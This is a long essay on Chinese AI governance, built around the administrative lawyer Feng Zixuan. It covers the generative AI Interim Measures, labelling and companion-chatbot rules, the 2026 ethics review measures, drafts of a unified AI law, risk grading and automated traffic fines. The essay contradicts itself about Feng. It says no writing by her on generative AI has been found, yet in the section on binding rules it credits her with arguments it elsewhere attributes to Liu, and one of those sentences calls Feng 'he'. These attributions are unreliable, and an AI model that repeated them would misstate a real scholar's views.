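# Feng Zixuan on the legal governance of AI in China

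## Feng Zixuan's career and the Chinese rules on generative AI

Feng Zixuan (冯子轩) is a Chinese administrative lawyer from Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing. Administrative law governs how public agencies make rules, grant permits, carry out inspections and impose fines, and how people and companies can challenge them in court. Feng's interests now extend to the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), though her current post and the titles and dates of her AI writings are unconfirmed.

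An administrative lawyer has good reason to study AI in China. The country has no single national statute covering AI as a whole, and agencies wrote most of the rules that deal with AI by name. A company that wants to offer a chatbot deals with an agency long before it deals with a court. It files documents, submits a security assessment and responds to orders to correct any problems the agency finds. Whether the agency had the power to impose a duty, and whether that duty is heavier than the risk warrants, are ordinary questions of administrative law. A lawyer who studies these agencies also ends up studying the software they use to prepare or make their own decisions, such as fines and permits.

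The available record of Feng's career comes from Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, which announced her as a visitor from November 2016 to October 2017. She took her master's degree, in constitutional and administrative law, and her doctorate at Southwest University of Political Science and Law. In 2009 and 2010 she was an assistant judge at the High People's Court of Chongqing, working on administrative litigation, which covers disputes between citizens or companies and government agencies. She became a lecturer in administrative law at Southwest in 2011 and an associate professor in 2013. By the time of the Toronto visit she was also a fellow of the university's China Arbitration Research Centre and had the title of Deputy Dean of Law Enforcement. Osgoode gives her name only in Roman letters, so identifying her as 冯子轩 relies on the matching name, university and field.

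Her research at that point concerned comparative administrative law, government regulation and public policy, chiefly environmental policy. The National Social Science Fund of China and its Chongqing counterpart funded her projects on environmental policy and the control of environmental risk. Osgoode also reports her view that better regulation is a key part of reforming Chinese government and can bridge the gap between public policy and enacted law. For example, to put a policy of cleaner rivers into practice, someone has to write discharge limits, permits and inspection routines for factories, and a court has to be able to check them.

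Studying environmental risk is decent preparation for studying AI regulation, because in both fields the regulator often has to act before anyone can prove harm. The link to Feng's work on AI is an inference, since AI was not among her listed interests in 2016. But the Chinese rules on generative AI fall between an announced policy and an enforceable duty.

### Statutes, ministry rules and soft law

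The rank of a Chinese legal text determines what it can do. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Ministries and agencies issue ministry rules (部门规章), which rank below those regulations. A ministry rule binds the companies it covers but has to stay within the statutes. Principles, guidelines and most standards are soft law, which guides conduct without legal penalties, although the state can make a particular standard mandatory.

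The main Chinese text on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, is a ministry rule. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told 钟 (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, a report from the prosecutors' newspaper, that this limits how courts can use it. A court can use the Interim Measures when it reasons about how much care a provider owed or what the industry standard was, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone infringed it. A novelist who sues an AI company over training data must therefore win under the Copyright Law, and the Interim Measures might at most help to show that the company was careless.

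Some Chinese lawyers want to put the central duties into higher-ranking law. In *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview in the national legal newspaper 法治日报, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment should in time rise above ministry rules. That would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. Yet Zhi also credits China's preference for small, quick, targeted rules with solving problems as they came up. An agency can write a ministry rule in months, so moving to higher-ranking law means giving up some speed. Zhi favors narrow rules first and a unified law once regulators understand the technology and its uses.

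Existing statutes are already important to AI governance in China. Zhi counts the Civil Code and the Criminal Law as the general framework, while the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law impose more specific duties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI. China has supplemented these statutes with rules specific to AI, issued one technology at a time.

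China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on deep synthesis in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The recommendation rules cover software that picks a user's next video, ranks search results or dispatches delivery drivers, as well as algorithms that generate content. A company may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and it must let users switch personalised recommendations off. Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulatory term for techniques that generate text, voices, music, images or virtual people. The main worry was deception, so a service that swaps faces or imitates voices must tell viewers that AI made the result.

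ChatGPT appeared only weeks before the deep synthesis rules came into force, and the Interim Measures were a quick response to ChatGPT. Seven departments led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them on 10 July 2023, according to *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* (2025), a preprint on the Measures. They took effect on 15 August, according to *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), a report by the law firm 金杜律师事务所 (King & Wood Mallesons).

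None of the later rules replaced the earlier ones. Regulators added labelling rules in September 2025, ethics review rules in March 2026 and rules on human-like companion services in July 2026. They also published a draft on digital humans in April 2026. A single product can fall under four or five of these at once. Zhang and Zhang, in *Logic and Pathways of Content Governance of Generative AI*, criticise the rules as piecemeal and poorly connected. They would assign duties by the kind of actor. Developers would face mainly soft law, with incentives to deal with risks in advance, while those who use the technology would face mainly hard law and penalties after the fact. By contrast, the Interim Measures place their binding duties on the company that provides the service.

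### The Interim Measures, applied to a chatbot

Suppose a company in Chongqing has trained its own language model and wants to open a free chatbot to anyone in China.

The company first has to know whether the Interim Measures apply. The Measures, as quoted in *生成式人工智能时代的使用者伦理研究* (闫 and 杨, 2024), define generative AI technology as models and related technology able to generate content such as text, images, audio and video. A chatbot plainly fits this definition, but the Measures apply to the company only if it offers the service to the public inside China. They do not apply while its engineers only test the model or its own staff use it for internal work. 解 and colleagues also list news publishing, film production and artistic creation as outside the scope, but this is a simplification. Where the state has special rules for those fields, those rules take precedence.

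**Training data.** Once the company plans a public launch, the Measures apply to its training data. The company must use data and base models from lawful sources and must not infringe others' intellectual property. The Han Kun lawyers advise keeping a ledger that records where each dataset came from, whether the source was lawful and who holds the rights, because the duties differ by type of source.

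Under this duty, the company may not infringe copyright, but the Copyright Law has no provision on training AI models, as Zeng pointed out to 钟. Some Chinese publishers now print a warning on the copyright page that forbids the use of the book for AI training. The Interim Measures leave it to copyright law to determine whether a company infringes by ignoring the warning, and copyright law has not settled the question. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, a law article on the risks of generative AI, argues in the developers' favor that the law should allow more reasonable use of copyrighted and personal data, because a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training set. The article treats the Measures as a basic framework with some defective clauses.

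Companies have less room for argument over personal data. In September 2025 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported that a firm supplying training data for generative models had processed faces and other sensitive biometric information without the required assessment of the effect on personal information. The local police penalised the firm and ordered it to correct the violation. The Personal Information Protection Law already requires this assessment, so no special AI rule was needed.

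**Security assessment and filing.** Before launch, the company has to decide whether its chatbot has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". This phrase recurs across the Chinese rules and refers, roughly, to services through which people can spread views or be moved to act together. It is hard to argue that a general chatbot open to everyone falls outside that description. If the chatbot fits it, the company must carry out a security assessment and file or register the generative AI service. The earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, which also cover text generators, require algorithm filing and a security assessment for services that fit the same description.

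According to 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), companies complained to the Zhejiang University scholars who wrote a draft AI law about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. The draft tries to address these problems.

The filing threshold is also the closest these provisions come to graded supervision, the principle that duties should be stricter or lighter depending on a service's type and risk. The Interim Measures adopt that principle alongside "inclusive and prudent" oversight, a standard Chinese phrase for giving new industries some room to develop. But the threshold is a crude form of grading because it sorts services into only two groups. A tutoring bot and a political discussion bot might both face the stricter duties, however much their risks differ. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language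 models* finds this kind of tension throughout the provisions, between managing AI's risks and fostering its development.

After launch, Article 9 of the Measures holds a chatbot's provider responsible for what the chatbot writes, as a producer of online information content. The provider therefore can't respond as a web host often can, by saying that a user wrote the offending post and that it removed the post on notice. *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development* records that critics objected during the public consultation that the burden on providers was inappropriate and would hold back the technology.

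In the report by 钟, Pan Jingui, a law professor at Feng's own university, defends strict treatment of developers. The old defence of technical neutrality rested on the provider having no real control over how people used its tool. A developer of generative AI, however, chooses the training data, designs the model and screens the output, which Pan considers substantial participation in making the content. The safe harbour rules that protect hosts therefore do not carry over directly. The argument is strong for kinds of output a developer could have foreseen and filtered, but weaker for a false sentence about an obscure person that no one at the company could have predicted. Zeng's test for liability leaves some room for that difference because it depends on who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could foresee the infringement.

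A case in Shanghai illustrates the foreseeable kind. In August 2025 prosecutors in Xuhui District found that a company had built a model that would produce images of soldiers smoking, with tattoos and in revealing clothes, when a user asked for them. If the Chongqing company's chatbot produced something unlawful, the company would have to deal with it promptly and then train the model further so that it stopped producing such content.

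**Users' personal information.** Article 9 also makes the provider responsible as a processor of personal information whenever such information is involved, which for a chatbot is nearly always. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and colleagues, and the company may want to train its models on those conversations. Whether adding a confidential conversation to a training database breaches the user's privacy is still debated, and a company that relies on one general consent box at sign-up is taking a risk.

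Since September 2025 the company has had to label its output in two ways. A visible label shows users that AI generated the content. A hidden label in the file's metadata contains the provider's name or code and a content number, so that investigators can trace the file after people share it. App stores must check for both labels when they review the product.

There is little evidence so far that labels work. 钟 cites media reports about a team at an unnamed university in western China, whose sample survey in late 2025 found users nearly 40% more inclined to question content of unknown origin after the labelling rules took effect. The same team helped trace one cross-border piece of AI-made fake news in 12 hours, compared with a previous average of 72. One case is weak evidence that tracing has become faster on average, and many AI-made short videos and livestreams still carry no label.

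The company's duties would grow if it gave the chatbot a personality and sold it as a friend. The July 2026 rules cover sustained emotional interaction that imitates a human being, but not ordinary customer service bots, question-answering tools or work assistants. The company would have to submit a security assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launched the feature, and again when it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It would have to verify ages and could not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide, the company would have to step in to help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

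## Feng on generative AI and on making ethics binding

Chinese regulators have made it a legal duty for providers of companion chatbots to help suicidal users, which was previously an ethical demand. Chinese lawyers disagree in print about how many other ethical demands should become law, and how soon. Feng's position is unknown. No text, abstract or citation of an article by her on generative AI has been found, though the Chinese academic database CNKI may hold one, so there is nothing of hers to compare with the ethics rules that China issued in 2026.

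A company can state on its website that AI systems should treat people fairly and do nothing more, and nobody can sue over it. *人工智能伦理的法律性质* (2024), an article on the legal nature of AI ethics, describes three ways in which lawyers try to give such principles more force, and ties each to a school of moral philosophy. Those who think in terms of duties tend to argue for new rights, for example by building on personality rights, which protect interests such as a person's name, likeness and reputation. A job applicant might then sue over a biased hiring tool. Those who judge rules by their consequences prefer soft law and new regulatory tools, while those who stress character look to professional ethics, as in medicine.

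The same article compares AI with biomedicine and derives three conditions for turning an AI ethics rule into law. Engineers must be able to build the rule into the technology, it must fit a particular use, and it must attach to steps in the technical process. "Respect human dignity" meets all three poorly. A requirement to log the data that trained each version of a model has little to do with dignity, but it meets the conditions well.

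### The case for binding rules

刘 (2024), then a doctoral student in law at Tongji University in Shanghai, argues in *论 Sora 的伦理风险与我国治理因应* that China's existing rules are too general to control the ethical risks of generative AI. His example is Sora, OpenAI's system for making video from a written prompt. He expects it to put film and television workers out of work, repeat the stereotypes in its training footage, and give fraudsters convincing fake videos of real people.

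The fraud risk is the easiest to accept, since face-swapping worried Chinese regulators well before Sora existed. The claim about jobs has weaker support. Liu predicts "absolute" unemployment, in which the technology creates no new jobs to replace the lost ones, and cites an estimate that machines might take over more than 710 of the world's 820 paid occupations by 2055. His source for this estimate is a 2017 business magazine article.

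Feng argues that the Interim Measures mostly state principles. For detail they refer to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but many provisions of those laws are also statements of principle. A company that wants to know what fairness requires of a video model therefore goes from one general clause to another. The existing rules on risk assessment mainly cover how an algorithm affects personal data at the collection stage, and leave out discriminatory output and job losses. Most of the detailed rules for users are in terms of service that the platform wrote alone and that users must accept before they can use the product.

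Liu proposes an ethics review of each generative model after its developers design it and before they launch it. Regulators would write separate review standards for each industry, starting from China's existing soft law on AI ethics, and make them compulsory for everyone who produces or uses training data. For high-risk uses, an agency could demand a systematic explanation of a discriminatory result and set a deadline for correcting it. For ordinary uses, an individual user could ask for an explanation of a single result. He also proposes hearings where the public could comment on an algorithm's design.

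He also makes a proposal about lawsuits. A film-maker who suspects that a company trained a video model on her films has to prove it, but the evidence is inside a model she can't inspect. Liu would still require her to prove fault, but the judge could lighten her burden of proof once she had gathered all the evidence she could. This is probably the article's best argument for binding law, because soft law such as a code of ethics can't change who has to prove what in court, however well a company follows it.

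Another argument for making ethics binding concerns competition. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants. One spends four months checking for bias against women, and the other launches immediately. If fairness is voluntary, the careful company pays for the checks and may lose customers to its rival in the meantime. A legal duty removes the rival's advantage, provided the regulator enforces it against both companies.

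Drafting such duties is hard, though, and one of Liu's own examples shows why. He writes that if a user asks Sora for a landscape, the video should normally be friendly to the environment, and that a video of a place where people live should fit the value of "harmony". A video depicting human evil would be acceptable only if the scene specially required it or if it served as a warning. He wants regulators to quantify what environmental friendliness and harmony require. It is hard to see how anyone could quantify the harmony of a street scene, and an official who tried would be making artistic decisions.

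Feng thinks China's data laws already place too heavy a duty of care on those who process data, and he would leave developers room for trial and error.

### The case for putting ethics first

Zhi Zhenfeng and Liu Jiakun (2024), in *伦理先行*, argue that it is too early for national legislation on generative AI. They say that existing Chinese legislation already sets minimum safety requirements, that nobody knows where the technology or the industry is heading beyond that, and that some of the security risks may be manufactured anxiety. That last criticism could fairly apply to the forecast about 710 occupations. Zhi later told the legal press that narrow rules should come before a unified law.

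They propose instead that developers, industry groups, civic organisations, the public and governing bodies first work out ethical norms together and adjust them through experience. The norms should be "incentive compatible", meaning that companies should have their own reasons to follow them. Once there is enough experience and conditions are right, the norms that people agree on would be written into law. For example, if most makers of hiring software came to test for bias in much the same way, legislators could put that test into a statute with some confidence that it worked.

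It is hard to know when the time is ripe. Companies agree most easily on norms that cost them little, and a company that profits from a harmful practice has reason to withhold its agreement. Waiting for consensus could therefore delay law longest where people need it most. Still, by 2026, after about four years of algorithm filing, Zhi wanted the filing duty to move in time into higher-ranking law.

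Qiu (2026) sets out the practical advantages of soft law in *International Practices and China's Reflections on Soft Law Governance*. Soft law costs less to make than legislation, can help identify new risks early, and can change as the technology does. It leaves companies more room to innovate, lets more groups take part in writing it, and helps countries cooperate before they are ready for a treaty. But Qiu accepts the main objection, that soft law is hard to enforce. Another problem is that the international texts keep growing in number, and they are fragmented and compete with one another. Qiu recommends that China combine soft law with hard law and adjust the two together. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't settle which norms need legal force now.

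Both camps expect some ethical norms to become law, and they disagree largely about whether it is worse to legislate too early or too late. A premature statute can fix the wrong duty in place for years. If legislation comes late, injured people are left with weak remedies, and companies may already have built their products around the practice it forbids.

Ethics review seems to avoid the choice, because the law can require a committee to examine a project but leave the ethical judgement to the committee. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that review in China has tended to become an empty formality. Zhao blames confusion about what the review is for, which has left its scope, standards and procedure vague. If Zhao is right, a law that simply requires more committees will mostly produce more paperwork. Committees judge whether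 research is reasonable by social norms that are not themselves compulsory, so Zhao would require them only in organisations that work in sensitive research fields. Regulators would then consider a committee's findings alongside the security assessment when deciding what to do about a risk.

### The ethics review measures of 2026

China went ahead with committees. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments published draft measures on AI ethics review for comment on 7 August 2025 and adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). Ten departments announced the measures publicly on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the text a "guideline" in English, which makes it sound like soft law.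 But the text's Chinese title uses 办法, the word for "Measures" in the title of the Interim Measures, and many of its articles impose duties.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial English translation of the ethics measures. The ethics measures cover AI research, development and other activities that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They can therefore apply while engineers are building and testing a model, a stage that the Interim Measures do not cover.

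Suppose a municipal hospital in Chongqing wants to develop software that sets patients' insulin doses without waiting for a doctor.

Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that carry out AI work are responsible for their own ethics review and must each set up a committee in line with China's 2023 general rules on ethics review in science. Each organization must give its committee staff, an office and money, and protect its independence. The members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If an organization has no committee, or its committee isn't up to the task, it sends the project to an outside service centre supervised by local authorities or a ministry.

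CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the 2025 draft, describes the committees' purpose more bluntly. They are to confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

The project leader applies by submitting a plan that explains how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the software and who is likely to use it. The application also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a written commitment to research ethics. At least five committee members from different fields must attend the meeting. The committee can invite outside advisers, but they have no vote.

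The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, although it can take longer over a complex case. The project leader then has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are good, the committee has seven working days to make a new decision. A project no riskier than daily life can go through a simplified review by two members, but it moves to the full procedure if there is any doubt or disagreement.

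The committee weighs the project's scientific and social value against its risks. It checks whether the choice of training data is reasonable and whether the team has guarded against bias. With insulin, one danger would be using a model trained mainly on middle-aged patients to set doses for children. The committee also considers whether the software stays reliable in extreme situations and whether users can intervene. The hospital must reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, protect private data, and keep logs that let an investigator trace an error through the data and the model.

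The list omits job losses, the harm 刘 puts first, though a committee could consider them under human well-being. It also relies on words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient", so the measures make the procedure compulsory but leave most of the substance to judgement. They include no public hearings of the kind 刘 proposed, and the hospital describes its data sources to the committee but has no general duty to publish them.

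Projects need a second review by outside experts if they develop any of three kinds of technology: systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; or highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health, such as the insulin software.

After the hospital's own committee passes the project, the hospital applies to the authority designated by Chongqing's government. A group of experts checks whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and replies within 30 days. The hospital's committee then makes the final decision based on that reply. It must normally review the project again at least every six months, compared with every twelve for ordinary projects, and it can suspend or end the work. A service centre can't carry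 out both the first and second reviews of the same project.

A general chatbot would seem to need outside experts too, because it can influence public opinion. But Article 26 allows an exception for products that already go through registration, filing or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. If that process includes compliance with ethical requirements, the second review may be unnecessary. If regulators decide that filing under the Interim Measures is enough, the company avoids another overlapping procedure, a burden of the kind companies complained about to the Zhejiang University drafters. But many of the most widely used generative services could then go without any outside expert review of their ethics.

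The introduction to the translation by Geopolitechs also tells companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the articles requires this.

The ethics measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other relevant laws. The law on personal information plainly applies if the hospital mishandles patients' records, but if it never convenes its committee and nobody is harmed, the penalty depends on whether one of those laws covers the omission. This is a modest gain for someone who wants binding rules because they are enforceable.

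The measures do only a little for fair competition. If two companies have nearly identical hiring tools that pose ethical risks, both must have them reviewed, but each can use its own committee, and one committee may be much stricter than the other. Organisations working on a project together can recognise one another's reviews, but this doesn't make reviews more consistent between rivals. Common standards might narrow the difference, and the measures encourage companies, universities and others to help write them.

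The measures give patients even less than the project leader, who can appeal against a refusal. A patient who receives the wrong dose can report a violation, but has no right under the measures to challenge the approval or claim compensation. The patient would have to seek compensation under other law, and might well face the problem of proof that 刘 describes.

Supporters of soft law can welcome much in the measures. The departments acted without a new statute and called them a trial. They also promised more help with ethics review for small and medium-sized firms, which China Electronics News presents as a way to lower compliance costs. This is close to the mixture of soft and hard law that Qiu recommends.

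The measures fit the sequence in Zhi and Liu less closely. Chinese policy did begin with general principles, in a 2022 document on the ethics of science and technology, and general review rules followed in 2023. But the AI measures took effect the day they were issued, before regulators had settled how the reviews should work in practice. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the ministry started a pilot programme in May 2026 to work this out. The programme begins in provincial-level regions that already have national pilot zones for AI, and it responds to risks that include algorithmic discrimination and users' emotional dependence on AI.

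## One AI law, graded risk and automated government decisions

The ethics review measures of 2026 added to an already large set of Chinese AI rules, and they rely on older statutes for their penalties. Some Chinese lawyers want a comprehensive AI law to bring order to these rules. Others think it is too early, and even supporters disagree about how to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. There is also a dispute over when a government agency may let software decide a case. Feng has no documented position on any of these questions. In the article on Sora, Liu (刘) criticizes the Interim Measures for mostly stating principles and the data laws for burdening companies too heavily, but these criticisms are not evidence of Feng's views.

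### Whether to pass a comprehensive AI law now

The State Council's 2023 legislative plan included an AI bill that it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Feng's university, took this as a sign that a unified law was close. Zheng's essay appears in *人工智能法* (2024), a collection by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues on what a statute should contain.

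Zheng also helped to write a full draft AI law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which seven drafters from seven institutions offered to legislators in March 2024. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law is listed first. Another drafter, Zhao Jingwu, later criticised ethics review as an empty formality. The draft has no official standing.

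The best argument for a statute is that it can change things a ministry rule can't, and copyright is the clearest example. Under Article 24 of the draft, a developer could train a model on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differed from the material's original purpose, did not interfere with its normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to mark the source conspicuously. Novelists might dislike this rule, but the present Copyright Law does not settle the question, and no ministry could write Article 24 on its own authority.

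Article 35 would create new rights against automated decisions. A person whose rights an AI system may significantly affect could demand an explanation from the provider, reject a decision made by AI alone, and ask for a new decision that involves a human.

Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and another of the drafters, adds a practical argument in the 2024 collection. Cheng writes that companies struggle to tell the assessment of a large model from its ethics review because the two partly overlap, and wants the statute to set up one system. The ethics measures have since eased the problem a little by making an exception for products that already go through filing, but this fix is fragile because it relies on a cross-reference between two ministry-level texts.

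A statute can also be lenient. In the same collection, Zhang Linghan proposes exempting scientific research and free open-source AI from the law, and excusing companies that follow the rules from some administrative and criminal liability. The last concession is large because a company can complete every required procedure and still sell something that hurts people. The victims would then have to rely mainly on civil claims.

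Mei (2025), in *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law*, argues that the time for a unified AI law is not yet fully ripe, for three reasons. Legislators have not finished changing how they think about AI. Law can respond to technology only late and to a limited degree. And a unified statute in a new field has to offer something new and form a coherent system, which a bundle of existing rules would not do. This objection is more theoretical than the ethics-first argument of Zhi and Liu Jiakun, who also favored waiting but worried mainly that nobody knew how the technology would develop.

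Mei would base the law on deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines, but does not think either foundation is ready. In Mei's view, transparency, accountability and explainability will not form a coherent theory until someone opens the "black box" of how these algorithms reach their results.

Zheng's 2024 essay contains a fair reply to much of this. No code has covered everything its society needed, and even China's Civil Code has many gaps, though its field is far more mature. An AI law could set down what people already agree on and leave the rest to later legislation. For instance, Zheng would leave out property rights in data because there is no consensus on them, and expects separate laws for uses such as self-driving cars. If Zheng is right, a first statute doesn't need to be as systematic as Mei wants.

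But Mei's doubt about explanation is harder to answer. Article 6 of the scholars' draft makes explainability a general principle, and Article 35 makes it a right. If a bank uses a deep-learning model to refuse a loan and its engineers can't say why the model produced that result, the bank will either break the law or give the customer a plausible explanation without knowing whether it is true. Writing the statute in general terms would not solve this problem.

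Zhang Linghan (2026), one of the drafters, makes the other version of the case for waiting. *Progressive AI regulation* defends the small, fast and targeted rules that China has issued so far. Regulators took up each technology as it began to cause public concern. In Zhang's account, this kept the rules close to concrete problems, and each new rule built on the last. The labelling duty, for example, appeared in the deep synthesis rules of 2022, and regulators worked it out in detail three years later.

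Zhang also describes the targeted rules as a step towards a more comprehensive and higher-level AI law. The 2026 article is therefore compatible with the 2024 draft if the targeted rules are a way of learning what that law should contain. The article, written for the state newspaper China Daily, explains what each rule was meant to do but gives no evidence that manipulation, fraud or emotional dependence fell afterwards. Yao Xu, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), also favours moving fast in small steps, arguing that the wider effects of something new may take ten years to become visible.

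The legislature has moved slowly so far. Three years after the State Council's plan, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, treated the drafting as still to come, although it described China's commitment to it as clear. It is unconfirmed whether an official draft exists yet.

### Grading risk by list or by setting

Almost everyone in this debate wants heavier duties for riskier systems, a principle the Interim Measures already adopt through graded supervision. The participants disagree about who decides which systems are risky and at what point that decision is made.

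The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the usual example of grading risk by list. Most of its duties apply only to AI that it classes as high-risk. As adopted, the Act has one list of product laws, such as the law on medical devices, and another of sensitive uses, such as the triage of emergency patients.

A medical chatbot might book appointments, explain blood tests and suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. In the EU, software that suggests a diagnosis normally counts as a medical device and needs an assessment by an outside body, which makes it high-risk under the Act. The maker would then need, among other things, risk management, technical records and human oversight. If the company sold a version that only booked appointments, it would probably have to do little more than tell patients they were talking to a machine.

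The advantage is that the company can work most of this out before it writes any code. The weakness is that the answer depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do, and patients don't read the statement of intended purpose. Someone with chest pain may well ask the booking version whether to go to hospital, and a chatbot built on a general language model may well reply.

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, study the EU law and recommend a more flexible approach for China. They list rigid regulatory methods as one of five faults in China's current AI law-making. They want regulators to adjust the rules to the setting where people use a system, so that control is neither excessive nor too weak. They would still set a clear safety minimum, partly to stop security concerns from spreading to every part of the industry.

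Under this method, the chatbot's classification would depend on where and how it was used. In a hospital where a nurse reads each suggestion before the patient sees it, a regulator might ask for little more than good records. If people used the same software at home at night, with nobody checking its suggestions, the regulator could demand stricter testing and quick access to a doctor. If complaints showed that patients were putting medical questions to the booking version, the regulator could raise its classification without waiting for anyone to amend a list.

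A company would find that harder to plan for. It might launch under light duties and face heavy ones six months later, or be judged differently in Chongqing and Shanghai. In the 2024 collection, Zhou Hui, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who worked on a rival expert draft, the Model AI Law, worries that vague standards for grading risk would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs.

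Zhou therefore prefers a short "negative list" of things that a company would need a licence to develop or provide. Other services would not need a licence, but would have to file with the regulator once they had enough users. Pure research would not have to file at all. This is admirably simple, but the number of users is a poor guide to medical risk. If the list left out medical chatbots, one that gave dangerous advice to 500 people might not have to file, even though a harmless one with millions of users would.

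The scholars' draft combines the two methods. In the collection, Zhang Linghan explains the draft's category of "critical AI", which covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses would probably qualify because of its effect on life, but one that books appointments probably would not. Critical AI would carry extra duties of risk assessment, disclosure and emergency planning. The government would revise the grading standards as technology, industries and settings changed.

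*中國人工智能立法* makes a more basic objection to lists. The essay argues that anxiety about AI leads people to lump together discrimination, privacy, lost jobs and loss of human control, as if they would all arrive at once from one uniform technology. A law built around such a list could fail to reflect what AI systems can do at each stage. The essay splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 智 (roughly, wisdom or understanding) and 能 (ability), and traces much of the risk to a mismatch between them. It argues that lawmakers should aim to match both to the task. A chatbot that writes a confident, fluent diagnosis without any grasp of the patient's history would be an example of ability without understanding. The distinction is a useful way to think about the danger, but a regulator would still need a test for when the match is good enough.

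In practice the two methods are more alike than they seem, because the EU's second list is a list of uses, and scholars who grade by setting soon produce lists of their own. Liu, who calls for review by setting in an article on Sora, sorts settings into high, medium and ordinary decision risk, and puts critical infrastructure, education, employment and criminal investigation in the top group. Medicine is not among the examples, which shows how easily a list can leave something out. *How to Resolve the Collingridge Dilemma in Generative Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) is sceptical of both approaches, because regulators work more slowly than developers and the usual regulatory tools predict new risks badly. It proposes room for experiments and tolerance of some errors, alongside clear duties, public participation and review.

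The medical chatbot's setting matters most after launch, when patients start to use it in ways its maker did not plan. Grading risk by setting would catch these uses better than a fixed list, if the regulator has the staff to monitor them. A regulator without that staff would do better with a list, which it can at least enforce before launch.

### When software may impose a fine

A driver in Chongqing moves into a bus lane to let an ambulance pass. A camera photographs her car, and software reads the number plate, picks the offence and sets the fine. She gets a text message without any police officer having looked at the picture.

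Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, governs the cameras police use to collect evidence. Police must use them in accordance with statutes or administrative regulations, place them reasonably, mark them clearly and publish their locations. They must also check a camera's record before using it as evidence, tell the driver promptly, and make it easy for the driver to see the record and reply. But Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, points out that Article 41 covers only the collection of evidence, not a platform that goes on to impose the fine by itself. According to Li, traffic police introduced both kinds of system on their own initiative, and rules confirmed them only after they had spread.

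The automatic fine also conflicts with two older duties. Before an agency imposes a penalty, it has to tell the person what it proposes to do and why, and consider any reply. The driver has a good reply, but software that issues the fine seconds after the photograph gives her no chance to make it. She may still get the fine cancelled afterwards, if she knows how to complain and thinks the amount justifies the effort. The agency must also give her reasons for its decision. A photograph and the number of a traffic rule explain why the software matched her to an offence, but not why the ambulance made no difference, because nobody considered it.

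Li's test is whether the software goes beyond the power that the law has already given the agency. If it does not, the agency can approve the system itself. If the software replaces officials in granting a benefit, the recipient should consent. If it replaces them in imposing a burden, such as a fine, the agency needs new authority from the law that created the power. On this view, the Chongqing police could not approve the platform themselves.

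Fu Chuangyu, a law professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, divides the cases differently. In *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, Fu (2025) considers only fully automated decisions and argues that no single test can settle when to allow them. Notice and consent can be enough where the law dictates the outcome once the facts are known. Systems that apply legal rules directly generally need ordinary statutory authority, while those based on machine learning need a stricter form of it.

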